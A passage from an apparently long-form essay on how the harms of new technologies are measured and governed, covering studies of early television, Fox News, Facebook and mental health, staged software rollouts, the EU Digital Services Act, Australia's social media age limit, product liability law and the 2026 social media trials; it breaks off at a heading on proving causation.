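People began to worry about television's effect on young children almost as soon as broadcasting started. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008) tested this fear in *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, using a 1965 national survey of schools. The survey included the test scores of more than 300,000 pupils in grades 6, 9 and 12, most of them born between 1948 and 1954.

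Suppose one city got television in 1948 and another in 1954. In the first city, pupils in all three grades could have watched throughout early childhood. In the second, the sixth-graders could have too, but the twelfth-graders were already six when their city's first station opened. If early viewing harms learning, the second city's twelfth-graders should do unusually well compared with its sixth-graders, and the first city should show no such difference. Permanent differences between the cities do not affect this comparison, because it compares grades within the same city.

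Gentzkow and Shapiro found no such pattern. They estimated that each extra year of television before age seven raised average scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. They could rule out a loss of more than about 0.03 standard deviations per year. By comparison, the Perry preschool programme, an experiment with children from poor families, raised scores by about 0.25 standard deviations per year.

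That does not rule out all harm. A loss of 0.03 a year would add up to 0.15 over the five years they studied, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. The average also combines different effects. Verbal and reading scores benefited most among children whose families did not speak English at home or whose mothers had not finished high school. For children with highly educated parents, the effect was smaller and may have been negative, perhaps because television replaced something more educational. The result applies only to 1950s programmes, to viewing before school age and to effects that lasted into adolescence.

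### Fox News on cable

Fox News began in October 1996 and had to persuade each cable company to carry it. By November 2000, AT&T's cable systems, some of which had belonged to a company that signed early, offered the channel in 32.5 per cent of their towns, while Adelphia, which signed late, offered it in 7.5 per cent. Often one town had the channel and a neighbouring town did not, for reasons unrelated to politics.

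DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections in 9,256 towns. The Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in similar nearby towns without it. They estimate that the channel moved about 200,000 votes nationally and about 10,800 in Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537. Florida was not among the 28 states in their data, so the Florida estimate assumes the effect was the same there.

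The result depends on the method of comparison. Without adjustment, the Republican vote share rose by 5.9 points in towns with Fox News and by 7.1 points in towns without it. The effect appears only after adjustment for local trends, population and cable system size. An earlier draft found no effect because it gave villages the same weight as large towns and included towns with unreliable data.

Three results favour the later version. Once DellaVigna and Kaplan had made these adjustments, a town's earlier voting did not predict whether it would get Fox News. Towns that had the channel by 2000 had not been moving towards the Republicans in elections before it existed, and towns that got it between 2000 and 2003 showed no effect in 2000.

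### What a staggered launch can reveal

The FCC imposed the freeze to solve an interference problem and resumed licensing once it had a new frequency plan. It did not use the freeze to decide how television should develop, though it could have. Gentzkow published his results 54 years after licensing resumed. Cable companies also did not use their uneven adoption of Fox News to decide whether to keep it. In both cases, outsiders measured the effects after the product had spread.

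A few researchers did compare children with and without television at the time. Eleanor Maccoby studied 622 children in Boston in 1950 and 1951 and found that those with a set at home went to bed almost half an hour later and spent less time on homework. Her study was useful, but it measured how children spent their time rather than what they learned, and it could not have revealed effects on voting because nobody was looking for them.

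Even someone who had looked for television's effect on turnout during the freeze would probably have missed it. At Gentzkow's average rate, turnout in a county that got television in late 1948 would have fallen by about 0.4 points by November 1950, the only midterm election during the freeze. Midterm turnout varied by 16 points between 1940 and 2000, for many reasons. Gentzkow needed more than 46,000 county election results, many of them from after the freeze, to separate television's effect from other causes.

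Another obstacle is spillover between places, which in its simplest form means that people in the comparison group use the product anyway. The last few areas to get their own stations, in 1960 or later, could already receive some broadcasts from neighbouring areas, and when Gentzkow included them, the estimated effects shrank. In a sample of 568 towns, 5.3 per cent of residents watched Fox News for at least half an hour a week where cable carried it, and 2.6 per cent did so where cable did not, for example by satellite. DellaVigna and Kaplan could adjust for this because they had data on viewing, but their estimate of the share of non-Republican viewers the channel won over was 3 to 8 per cent using one measure of the audience and 11 to 28 per cent using another.

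Effects on people who never use the product are harder to adjust for. Suppose television lowers turnout by 3 points in places with television, and by 1 point in places without it because candidates hold fewer local meetings once they can campaign on the air. Comparing the two would give an estimated effect of 2 points. If television also changes national politics equally everywhere, the comparison won't detect that change, however large it is.

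Slow changes are hard to detect because the comparison group is eventually exposed too. By 1960, the areas that got television late had almost caught up in ownership, so Gentzkow could not tell whether the effect on turnout was lasting or fading. Depending on what else he allowed for, his estimates implied it would die out after 6 years or after 93. Gentzkow and Shapiro partly avoided this problem because a child who missed television before the age of seven could not make up for it later, so the difference between school grades remained. Changes in how a whole society talks or votes leave no such permanent comparison group.

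Fox News's influence also took time to develop. DellaVigna and Kaplan found only a small further shift between 2000 and 2004, which could have been due to chance. *From viewers to voters* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2024) followed the channel's influence until 2020 and found that it had moved Americans' political views and party loyalties to the right and helped Republican candidates at several levels of government over the previous decade. A review after the first few years might have measured only the beginning of this effect.

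A longer delay would give researchers more time, but some people would have to go without the technology for longer. To learn about television's lasting effects on politics, the FCC would have had to keep some counties without it well into the 1960s, when almost nine in ten American households already had a set.

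## Digital platforms: phased launches and duties added later

Software companies stagger their launches on purpose, choose at random who gets a new feature first, and have results within days, whereas economists worked out the effects of the accidental television freeze half a century later. But the companies designed these tests to protect the product, and the tests can miss many of the harms that legislators later wrote rules about.

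### Releasing to 1 per cent first

A programmer wraps new code in a "feature flag", a switch that the company can turn on or off for each user without anyone installing a new version. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes turning a feature on for a small share of users and enlarging that share in stages until everyone has it. If software picks the first users at random, the others serve as a comparison group, as in a drug trial. The company watches for crashes, slow loading and any drop in use of the product. If one of these measures worsens by more than a set amount, a monitoring program can switch the feature off within minutes.

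Checking the figures every day makes false alarms more likely. If a company tests a harmless feature ten times at the usual 5 per cent significance level as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19 per cent. Sequential tests keep the overall chance at 5 per cent by setting a stricter threshold for each check.

These comparisons can be far more sensitive than drug trials. A service with 100 million users can release a change to 1 per cent of them first and compare those million people with a million others. If 1 per cent of users would normally have a crash during the test, the company has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 1.04 per cent.

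A large sample doesn't help detect a harm that nobody measures, though. A feature that keeps people scrolling past midnight increases use, so the company may count it as a success. Slow harms also go undetected, because a rollout often lasts only days or weeks.

A harmful feature can look like a success in a test if it also affects people who don't have it, a problem that also complicated the television studies. Suppose a feature for sharing party photographs gives each person who has it a benefit of 1, but also makes everyone feel left out, which lowers each person's well-being by 3 times the share of people who have it. In a test on 1 per cent of users, everybody loses 0.03, so people with the feature end up at 0.97 and people without it at −0.03. The company sees a difference of 1 and launches the feature. Once everyone has it, each person is at 1 − 3, or −2. A larger random sample would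 not have revealed this, because the difference between the two groups is 1 at any sample size.

Testing on whole schools or towns could reveal harm from a platform. Facebook's original launch came close to such a test, although the company did not choose the places at random and was not looking for harm.

### Facebook's spread across colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted other American colleges over the next two and a half years, using college email addresses to check who could join. It expanded gradually because it had limited server capacity and wanted to seem exclusive and keep together people who already knew one another. In September 2005, a year before Facebook opened to the general public, about 85 per cent of students at colleges with access already had a profile.

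*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined Facebook's launch dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey from 2000 to 2008. Like Gentzkow's study of television, it compared changes at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes over the same period at colleges whose access had stayed the same.

Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. They estimate that this is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25 to 27 per cent, or to about 22 per cent of the effect that losing a job has on mental health. The harm was greater among students who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. They think Facebook made it easier for students to compare themselves unfavourably with others.

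They also calculate that Facebook could account for about 24 per cent of the rise in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019. The launch raised the share of students reporting severe depression by 2.96 percentage points, and the total rise was about 12.15 points. But this calculation assumes that students' use of Facebook and its effects stayed much the same after 2005, and that the effects did not build up over time. The study's results cast doubt on the last assumption, because the harm grew with exposure. The 24 per cent figure is therefore much weaker evidence than the 0.085 estimate.

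Eckles (2023) also questions that estimate in *thefacebook and mental health trends*. Elite universities received Facebook first, and community colleges were among the last. Students in the earliest group already had worse mental health than those in the latest, by about as much as the estimated effect of Facebook. The method assumes that mental health in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without Facebook, but Eckles doubts this is true of students at Harvard and at a community college. When the earliest group is excluded, the estimate falls to 0.059 and is no longer statistically significant.

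Braghieri and colleagues reply that the estimate should fall when the earliest group is left out, because those students were more vulnerable and had used Facebook for longer. They found no sign that the groups were diverging before Facebook arrived. They also compared students at the same college who had been exposed for different lengths of time, which avoids comparing elite colleges with community colleges. Eckles, who once worked for Facebook, still considers the study's approach more promising than most research on the subject. The study provides evidence that Facebook did some harm to students, but the amount is uncertain, and Facebook had no news feed when most of these colleges joined.

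### Paying people to leave

Other researchers pay a random group of users to close their accounts. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest such experiment, which involved 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. The researchers offered 27 per cent of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone would experience closing an account.

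Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, which was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they tested. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (2024), a paper on the same experiment, reported little or no effect on political views.

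People who left Facebook or Instagram mostly used other apps instead. Leaving Facebook cut use of it by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9, and people who left Instagram did not reduce their total app use. The experiment therefore mainly compares Facebook and Instagram with other apps, and provides little evidence about the effects of spending less time on a phone. Fewer than 1 per cent of the people invited completed the study. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and text.

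Smaller experiments have produced conflicting results. Allcott and colleagues calculate an average gain of 0.11 standard deviations across seven earlier experiments. But a review in *Scientific Reports*, summarised by Petrova (2026) in *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*, found that giving up social media entirely made people feel neither better nor worse.

### Why leaving alone differs from everyone joining

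| | Braghieri and colleagues | Allcott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | A whole college gained access | Individuals left while most others stayed |
| Length of exposure or absence | Up to about two and a half years | Five weeks longer than the comparison group |
| Product | Facebook before and shortly after it had a news feed | Facebook in 2020 |
| Estimated effect of Facebook | 0.085 worse | 0.060 better after leaving |
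| Plausible range | About 0.02 to 0.15 | About 0.03 to 0.09 |

The ranges overlap, so the two estimates do not contradict each other. It is harder to tell from either how social media has affected a generation of teenagers. In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) points out that critics of social media are concerned with the effect of millions of teenagers joining for years, whereas most experiments measure the effect of one person leaving for weeks. Someone who has learned to compare herself with others online may keep doing so after closing her account. And if her friends now make their plans online, leaving may cut her off from them. Small effects in these experiments are therefore poor evidence that social media has done little harm. Felton doesn't conclude that the harm is large, and suggests randomising whole groups to measure it.

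In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tried to measure the effects on other people directly by offering more than 1,000 American college students choices with real money at stake. TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to give up the app for four weeks while everyone else kept it. But they would have paid $24 for all the participants at their university, themselves included, to give it up. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $6. Of the students who did not use TikTok, 83 per cent would have paid to remove it from campus.

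Bursztyn and colleagues call this a "product market trap", in which people use something because others do, even though they wish it did not exist. By the usual economic measure, the $55 would count as evidence that TikTok benefits its users. The number of users who are trapped is less clear. In the choices involving money, 60 per cent of TikTok users preferred to have it removed from campus, but only 33 per cent said in a survey they would prefer a world without it.

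Some evidence suggests that one person's use of a platform has little effect on other people. The college study's estimate for severe depression was close to the result of an earlier experiment in which individuals left Facebook while their friends stayed. If friends' use had caused most of the harm, the effect on a whole college should have been much larger than the effect on individuals. But the studies covered different people and years, and TikTok in the 2020s may work differently from Facebook in 2005.

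### Myanmar

In Myanmar, Facebook grew faster than its ability to monitor what people were posting. Few people had internet access before the government opened the mobile market to foreign companies in 2014. The price of a SIM card then fell from hundreds of dollars to about $1.50, and many people used Facebook for nearly everything they did online. In 2016 Facebook introduced a basic version that people could use without paying for data. By 2018 Facebook had close to 20 million users in a country of more than 50 million.

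The number of reviewers did not keep pace. Reuters reported in 2018 that only two of Facebook's reviewers spoke Burmese in early 2015. Many phones also used a non-standard code for Burmese letters, so software had more trouble finding abusive posts. Facebook had reason to worry by July 2014, when a false rape accusation spread on the site and set off riots in Mandalay in which two people died. Researchers and activists also warned the company repeatedly about hatred of Muslims.

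In August 2017, after attacks by Rohingya militants, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council reported in 2018 that 10,000 deaths was a conservative estimate. It described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hate and called the company's response "slow and ineffective". Facebook removed the army chief's account in August 2018, a year after the campaign began.

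The company also published an assessment in November 2018 that it had commissioned from BSR, a business and human rights consultancy. Facebook accepted BSR's conclusion that the company had not done enough before that year to prevent people from using the site to incite violence. BSR also described Facebook's benefits for free expression in Myanmar and stressed that the company could not solve the country's political and ethnic conflicts alone. Facebook had about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers by the end of 2018.

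Nobody knows how many people would have died without Facebook. Myanmar's army carried out the campaign and had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before the site existed. Braghieri and colleagues cite studies that found an increase in hate crimes as Twitter and the Russian network VK spread, so some effect in Myanmar is plausible. The UN mission called for an independent investigation of the link between posts and violence. Facebook had tested its software on millions of people, but it could not provide data on hate speech for Myanmar, which the mission said it regretted.

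### Europe's duties for large platforms

The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The first 19 services had to comply from August 2023.

A platform must assess its "systemic" risks every year, including illegal content, threats to elections and harm to children or mental health. It must also do so before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. It does not need permission to launch, but it has to reduce the risks it finds, for example by changing how it recommends content or by verifying advertisers.

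Each year the platform pays an independent auditor to check its compliance. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national authority have been able to request internal data to study the risks. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

The duty to assess risks before launch soon led TikTok to withdraw a new feature. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, but it had not first submitted a risk assessment. The Commission opened a case and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself within days and agreed in August to withdraw them from the EU permanently. The rewards were much easier to withdraw than an established feed because few people had come to depend on them.

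Cases about established features have taken longer. The Commission issued the first fine in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million for misleading users with its blue tick, keeping an inadequate record of advertisements and obstructing researchers. In November 2026, the EU told TikTok to change its main "For You" feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

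On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, including fake videos of public figures recommending investments. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that millions of these advertisements had appeared billions of times in the EU. The risk had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. The Commission had opened the investigation in April 2024, and Meta can still contest the finding before any decision or fine.

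If the Commission is right about Meta, a company can report the same risk year after year without doing enough about it. The law's first full evaluation is not due until November 2027. Until then, fines and preliminary findings are evidence of how platforms behaved, but they cannot establish whether the law has made users safer.

### Australia's minimum age

Since 10 December 2025, large platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from holding accounts. A platform that fails to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks.

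Children's lives changed much less than one would expect from that number. The share of children with accounts fell from 52 to 42 per cent, according to Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026), a report on research by the country's internet regulator. More than eight in ten teenagers were still using social media after three months. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026) reports that most children aged 10 to 15 used it as often as before, and that parents knew less about what they were doing. The regulator blamed ineffective age checks. Holt's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (2026) reports no significant change in children's use of AI chatbots.

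The government compared the age limit to minimum drinking ages, which can be useful even though some teenagers drink. CNA's *Australia's social media ban turns one, but most teens are still online* (2026) reports that the government also accused platforms of complying slowly to discourage other countries from copying the law. Three months is too short to judge a law intended to change how children grow up. But if younger teenagers are also caught in the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, a limit that most of them evade does not remove the pressure to join.

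Australia also introduced the limit everywhere on the same day. If some states had started a year earlier than others, researchers could have compared children's sleep and mental health across states, as economists did with television.

### Whether earlier rules would have helped

Critics of the platforms argue that governments waited to act until billions of people depended on these services, by which time the services were hard to change. In the United States, the risk of lawsuits gave platforms less reason for caution because Section 230, a 1996 law, protects them from most claims over what users post. Events in Myanmar support the critics' argument. Warnings came years before the worst violence, and Facebook, which made almost $16 billion in profit in 2017, could easily have afforded the most obvious precaution, hiring 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers.

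The evidence on teenagers' mental health does not support such a confident conclusion. The World Happiness Report (2026) finds that differences between countries in how strongly social media use is linked to wellbeing do not account for the large falls in wellbeing among young people in English-speaking countries and Western Europe. For girls in Britain and Ireland, a strong sense of belonging at school is linked to a gain in life satisfaction four times as large as the one linked to low rather than high social media use. These are correlations, and Felton's objection applies to comparisons between individual users, so they don't rule out a large effect from everyone joining social media. But they make it hard to say how much harm earlier rules would have prevented.

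Earlier rules could also have blocked benefits. In pilots described in the UK government's *Social media restriction pilots Final Report A*, young people reported better sleep, mood and concentration when they used social media less. But many relied on apps such as Snapchat to keep in touch with friends. Braghieri and colleagues also caution that harm to mental health does not prove that social media is bad for people overall.

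An approval requirement in 2004 would have favoured Friendster, then the leading social network, over Facebook, a new site run by students. Europe's 2018 privacy law suggests that regulation can discourage new entrants. Economists led by Rebecca Janssen found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half.

A regulator in 2004 would not have had the evidence to make a good decision either. Braghieri and colleagues needed several years of surveys, and most of the colleges that did not yet have Facebook got it by the end of 2005. To learn about longer-term effects, a regulator would have had to make some colleges wait much longer, as with television, when nobody had shown that the site did any harm.

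There is therefore a much stronger case for limited early duties than for requiring approval of every new platform. A government could have required a large platform to employ enough reviewers who spoke a country's language before promoting itself there, and to give researchers data on its effects. Neither duty would have required officials to decide in advance whether social media was good for people. A size threshold like Europe's would have exempted small platforms such as student projects.

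## Making developers pay for harm

Some rules require a company to take specific steps in advance, such as hiring reviewers or sharing data. Liability leaves those decisions to the company but makes it pay if its product hurts someone. This can still change the launch, because executives can anticipate the damages the company might owe.

In the mosquito spray example, an early launch brings the company $10 million and causes $15 million in expected damage to outsiders. A company that expects to pay for all of that damage would lose $5 million on average by launching early, so it runs the tests even if no official requires them.

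This incentive weakens easily. If the company expects victims to recover only 60 per cent of their $15 million in losses, it will launch because it expects to pay only $9 million. It will also launch if it expects to pay in full but ten years late, since at 5 per cent interest, $15 million due in ten years is worth only about $9.2 million today. Courts can correct for the delay by adding interest, but the executives who chose the launch date may have left before the company has to pay.

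### Strict liability and negligence

Strict liability makes a company pay for any harm its product causes, however careful it was, while negligence makes it pay only if it took too little care. American judges often decide negligence using a test from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. The test requires any precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. A company that refuses to spend $5 million to remove a 1 per cent chance of $1 billion in harm is negligent by this test, because the expected harm is $10 million.

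Either rule gives a company a reason to take that precaution, provided it can pay its debts. The rules differ in who bears the harm that remains after every sensible precaution. Strict liability makes the company pay for this harm, so the company raises its price or sells less. Negligence leaves the harm with the victims, so a company may sell too much of a product that is dangerous even when carefully made. Negligence also requires a court to decide what a careful company would have done, which is difficult when a technology is too new to have any settled practice. But strict liability can discourage products that help people who never pay for them, as the models of testing and liability show. American product law is strict about manufacturing faults but closer to negligence about designs and warnings.

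### When liability works better than regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives the standard account of when to rely on lawsuits and when to rely on rules, based on four conditions.

| Condition | Favours liability | Favours regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The company knows more | The authority knows more |
| Ability to pay | The company could pay for all the harm | The harm could exceed the company's assets |
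| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can tell who hurt them | The harm is thinly spread, slow or hard to trace |
| Running costs | Accidents are rare, so courts hear few cases | An authority can check a simple rule cheaply |

The conditions often conflict. A drug company knows more about its drug than the FDA does, which favours liability. But a patient who has a heart attack rarely suspects a painkiller, which favours regulation. Shavell thought societies had generally chosen sensibly between the two.

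### When the company cannot pay

Suppose the company that could remove a 1 per cent chance of $1,000 million in harm for $5 million is worth only $200 million. The expected harm is still $10 million, but the company cannot lose more than it has, so its expected liability is 0.01 × 200 = $2 million. It saves $3 million by skipping the precaution. In general, a company takes a precaution that removes a risk only if

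*p* × *q* × min(*H*, *A*) > *c*,

where *p* is the chance of the harm, *q* is the chance that the victims sue and win, *H* is the size of the harm, *A* is the company's assets and *c* is the cost of the precaution. If the victims are certain to win, the company needs assets of more than $500 million before the precaution pays. If they win only half the time, even a company worth $1,000 million merely breaks even. Higher damages make no difference to a company that is already unable to pay.

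A government could make the company insure against the full $1,000 million. An insurer that can check for the precaution would charge at least $10 million without it and very little with it, so the company would spend the $5 million. If the insurer can't check, it has to charge the same either way, and the precaution saves the company nothing. Insurers also set prices from past losses, which a new technology doesn't have. The United States already requires each nuclear operator to buy $500 million of private cover and share the cost of larger accidents with the other operators, up to a total of about $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total, so losses above it are uninsured.

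In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. In the example, the company avoids paying for 0.01 × $800 million = $8 million of the expected harm from the disaster. Suppose the same fault also has a 20 per cent chance of causing a small accident. If courts add $8 million / 0.20 = $40 million to the damages for that accident, the company's expected cost returns to the full $10 million, and it takes the precaution.

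To set that figure, a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has not happened. The U.S. Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages, and $40 million would be 40 times the damages for an accident that cost $1 million. The penalty also gives companies a reason to hide near misses, and it does nothing about a disaster that happens without an earlier near miss.

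The simplest remedy is for the regulator to require the precaution, but the regulator has to know that it exists and which companies need it. If every company had to take it, one with a tenth of the risk would spend $5 million to prevent $1 million in expected harm. Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) concludes that it is generally best to combine regulation with liability, because regulators lack information, while companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. A moderate rule for everyone restrains companies with few assets, and liability gives richer and riskier ones a reason to do more than the rule requires.

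### Safer products or fewer products

Companies often say that lawsuits stop them from inventing things. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared the liability costs of American manufacturers with their research spending. Higher liability costs went with more research up to a moderate level, presumably because companies were designing safer products, but with less research at very high levels. At the average level, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15 per cent. The comparison is only moderately good evidence that liability caused these differences, because industries with high liability costs differ from others in many ways.

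Around 1990, a maker of faulty jaw implants went bankrupt, and its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on them, and several large suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compares medical implants with other medical devices before and after these events. Innovation in implants fell sharply, but the suppliers patented about as many new polymers as before. Implants brought the suppliers very little income, so dropping these customers was cheaper than defending more lawsuits. In 1998, Congress gave suppliers special protection from such lawsuits.

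Lawsuits against device makers had a milder effect. Galasso and Luo, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that companies introduced fewer new devices of the kinds that attracted lawsuits. But the decline did not spread to other kinds, the companies' patenting did not slow, and the lawsuits appear to have led them to develop safer devices.

Liability can also make users careless. A 1994 law ended most claims against the makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, 2012) found that planes became less likely to crash after that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care once they could no longer sue the maker.

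In these studies, liability does the most damage when it falls on a company with little to gain from the product and little control over its safety. They do not support the claim that liability generally stifles invention. None of them measures whether patients or pilots were better off overall, which depends partly on whether the missing products were useful or dangerous.

### Lawsuits after approval

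The U.S. Supreme Court has treated medical devices and drugs differently in deciding whether people can sue over injuries from a product that a regulator has approved.

A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on the label. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred the claim against the manufacturer. A 1976 law prevents states from adding to the FDA's requirements for medical devices, and a jury that finds an approved design unsafe is in effect adding one. This protection, called preemption, applies to devices that went through full premarket approval. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each one, compared with 20 hours for a device it cleared because it resembled an existing one. Patients can still sue a manufacturer that broke the FDA's rules.

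A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court let Diana Levine, a musician, keep damages of more than $6 million. She had lost part of an arm to gangrene after an injection of Wyeth's anti-nausea drug reached an artery. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but the law on drugs has no clause like the one for devices, and Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for permission. In 2011 the Court barred similar claims against makers of generic drugs, who must copy the brand-name label. A patient's right to damages can therefore depend on whether the pharmacist supplied the brand-name drug or a generic.

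In *Riegel*, Justice Antonin Scalia argued that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped, so it tends to demand too much safety. The same imbalance pushes regulators towards delay. But approval depends on what was known at launch, and about a third of new medicines later have a safety event. A company that cannot be made to pay for harms discovered later has less reason to look for them. Galasso and Luo also found that preemption substantially changes how likely lawsuits are, so it probably removes some of the pressure that made devices safer. Preemption is easiest to defend if the regulator reviewed the product thoroughly and keeps watching it.

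### Compensation without fault

In the early 1980s, American parents sued the makers of whooping cough vaccine, claiming it had caused brain damage. Several manufacturers left the market, and officials feared a shortage. In 1986, Congress replaced most of these lawsuits with a public fund, which it finances through a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

An official table lists injuries and the time within which they must begin. For rotavirus vaccines, it lists intussusception, the bowel obstruction that led to RotaShield's withdrawal, if it begins 1 to 21 days after a dose. A family with a listed injury does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless or that the vaccine caused the injury, although the government can try to show that something else caused it. The fund pays medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It has paid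 out more than $5 billion.

The tax is the same for a safer vaccine as for a more dangerous one, so it gives manufacturers no reason to make their vaccines safer. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the 1986 law also bars claims that a vaccine's design was unsafe. The arrangement therefore relies on the FDA and the CDC to find dangerous vaccines. Whether injured people are compensated also depends on how generous officials are. Covid-19 vaccines came under a separate programme with a one-year filing deadline and a stricter standard of proof, and by 2025 it had paid only a few dozen of more than 13,000 claims.

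### Section 230 and the trials of 2026

Congress gave platforms much broader protection than vaccine makers and created no fund for people the platforms harmed. Section 230 prohibits courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that the law protected AOL even though a man had told the company about defamatory posts that falsely connected him with the Oklahoma City bombing.

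Lawyers later got around the law by suing over a platform's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents blamed a fatal high-speed crash on a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. A federal appeals court allowed the case to proceed because the company had made the filter itself. In 2026, claims about features such as endless scrolling and autoplay went to trial on the same argument.

In March, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and $3 million in punitive damages. The judge rejected the companies' Section 230 argument and refused to order a new trial, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). ABC News' *YouTube joins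 Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies appealed in July. A second Los Angeles trial ended without a verdict. Meta, TikTok and YouTube had already settled with the two teenage plaintiffs, and Snap settled shortly after jury selection began, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026).

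New Mexico's case against Meta had two parts. In March, a jury found that the company had broken consumer law 75,000 times by misleading young people about its platforms, and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million. In August, a judge ruled that Facebook and Instagram were also a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the health and safety of the community. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) orders Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm. Meta told Source NM that it would appeal. In October, New Mexico won a separate $25 billion penalty over allegations about user data. Legal experts expect an appeals court to cut it, according to *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026).

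School districts have brought about 1,200 similar lawsuits to recover what they spend on students' mental health. The companies settled the first, brought by a small Kentucky district, for $27 million, according to Bloomberg's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* (2026).

The largest settlement came in August, in the second week of a federal trial brought by 29 states. Meta agreed to pay 51 states and territories at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if its main rivals accept similar terms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion in 'largest Big Tech* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes Meta must make for users under 18, including a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., both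 of which only a parent can lift, and no visible like counts. An independent auditor will check compliance. The daily limit falls to one hour if the rivals agree to similar terms, so Meta does not have to accept the strictest rules while teenagers can switch to TikTok. The federal judge has approved the deal with the 29 states, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

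The minimum payment is about $1.2 billion a year, or 2 per cent of Meta's 2025 profit of roughly $60 billion. The limits on use may cost the company more, and they resemble rules a regulator might have written. They came 16 years after Instagram's launch. Because of Section 230, Instagram's designers had little reason to expect, when they chose its features, that the company would have to pay for any harm they caused.

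Higher courts could still undo parts of this. Massachusetts' highest court ruled in April that Section 230 does not bar the state's claims about Instagram's design. But in August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided only that the companies had appealed too early and left the Section 230 question open, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026).

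### Proving the cause

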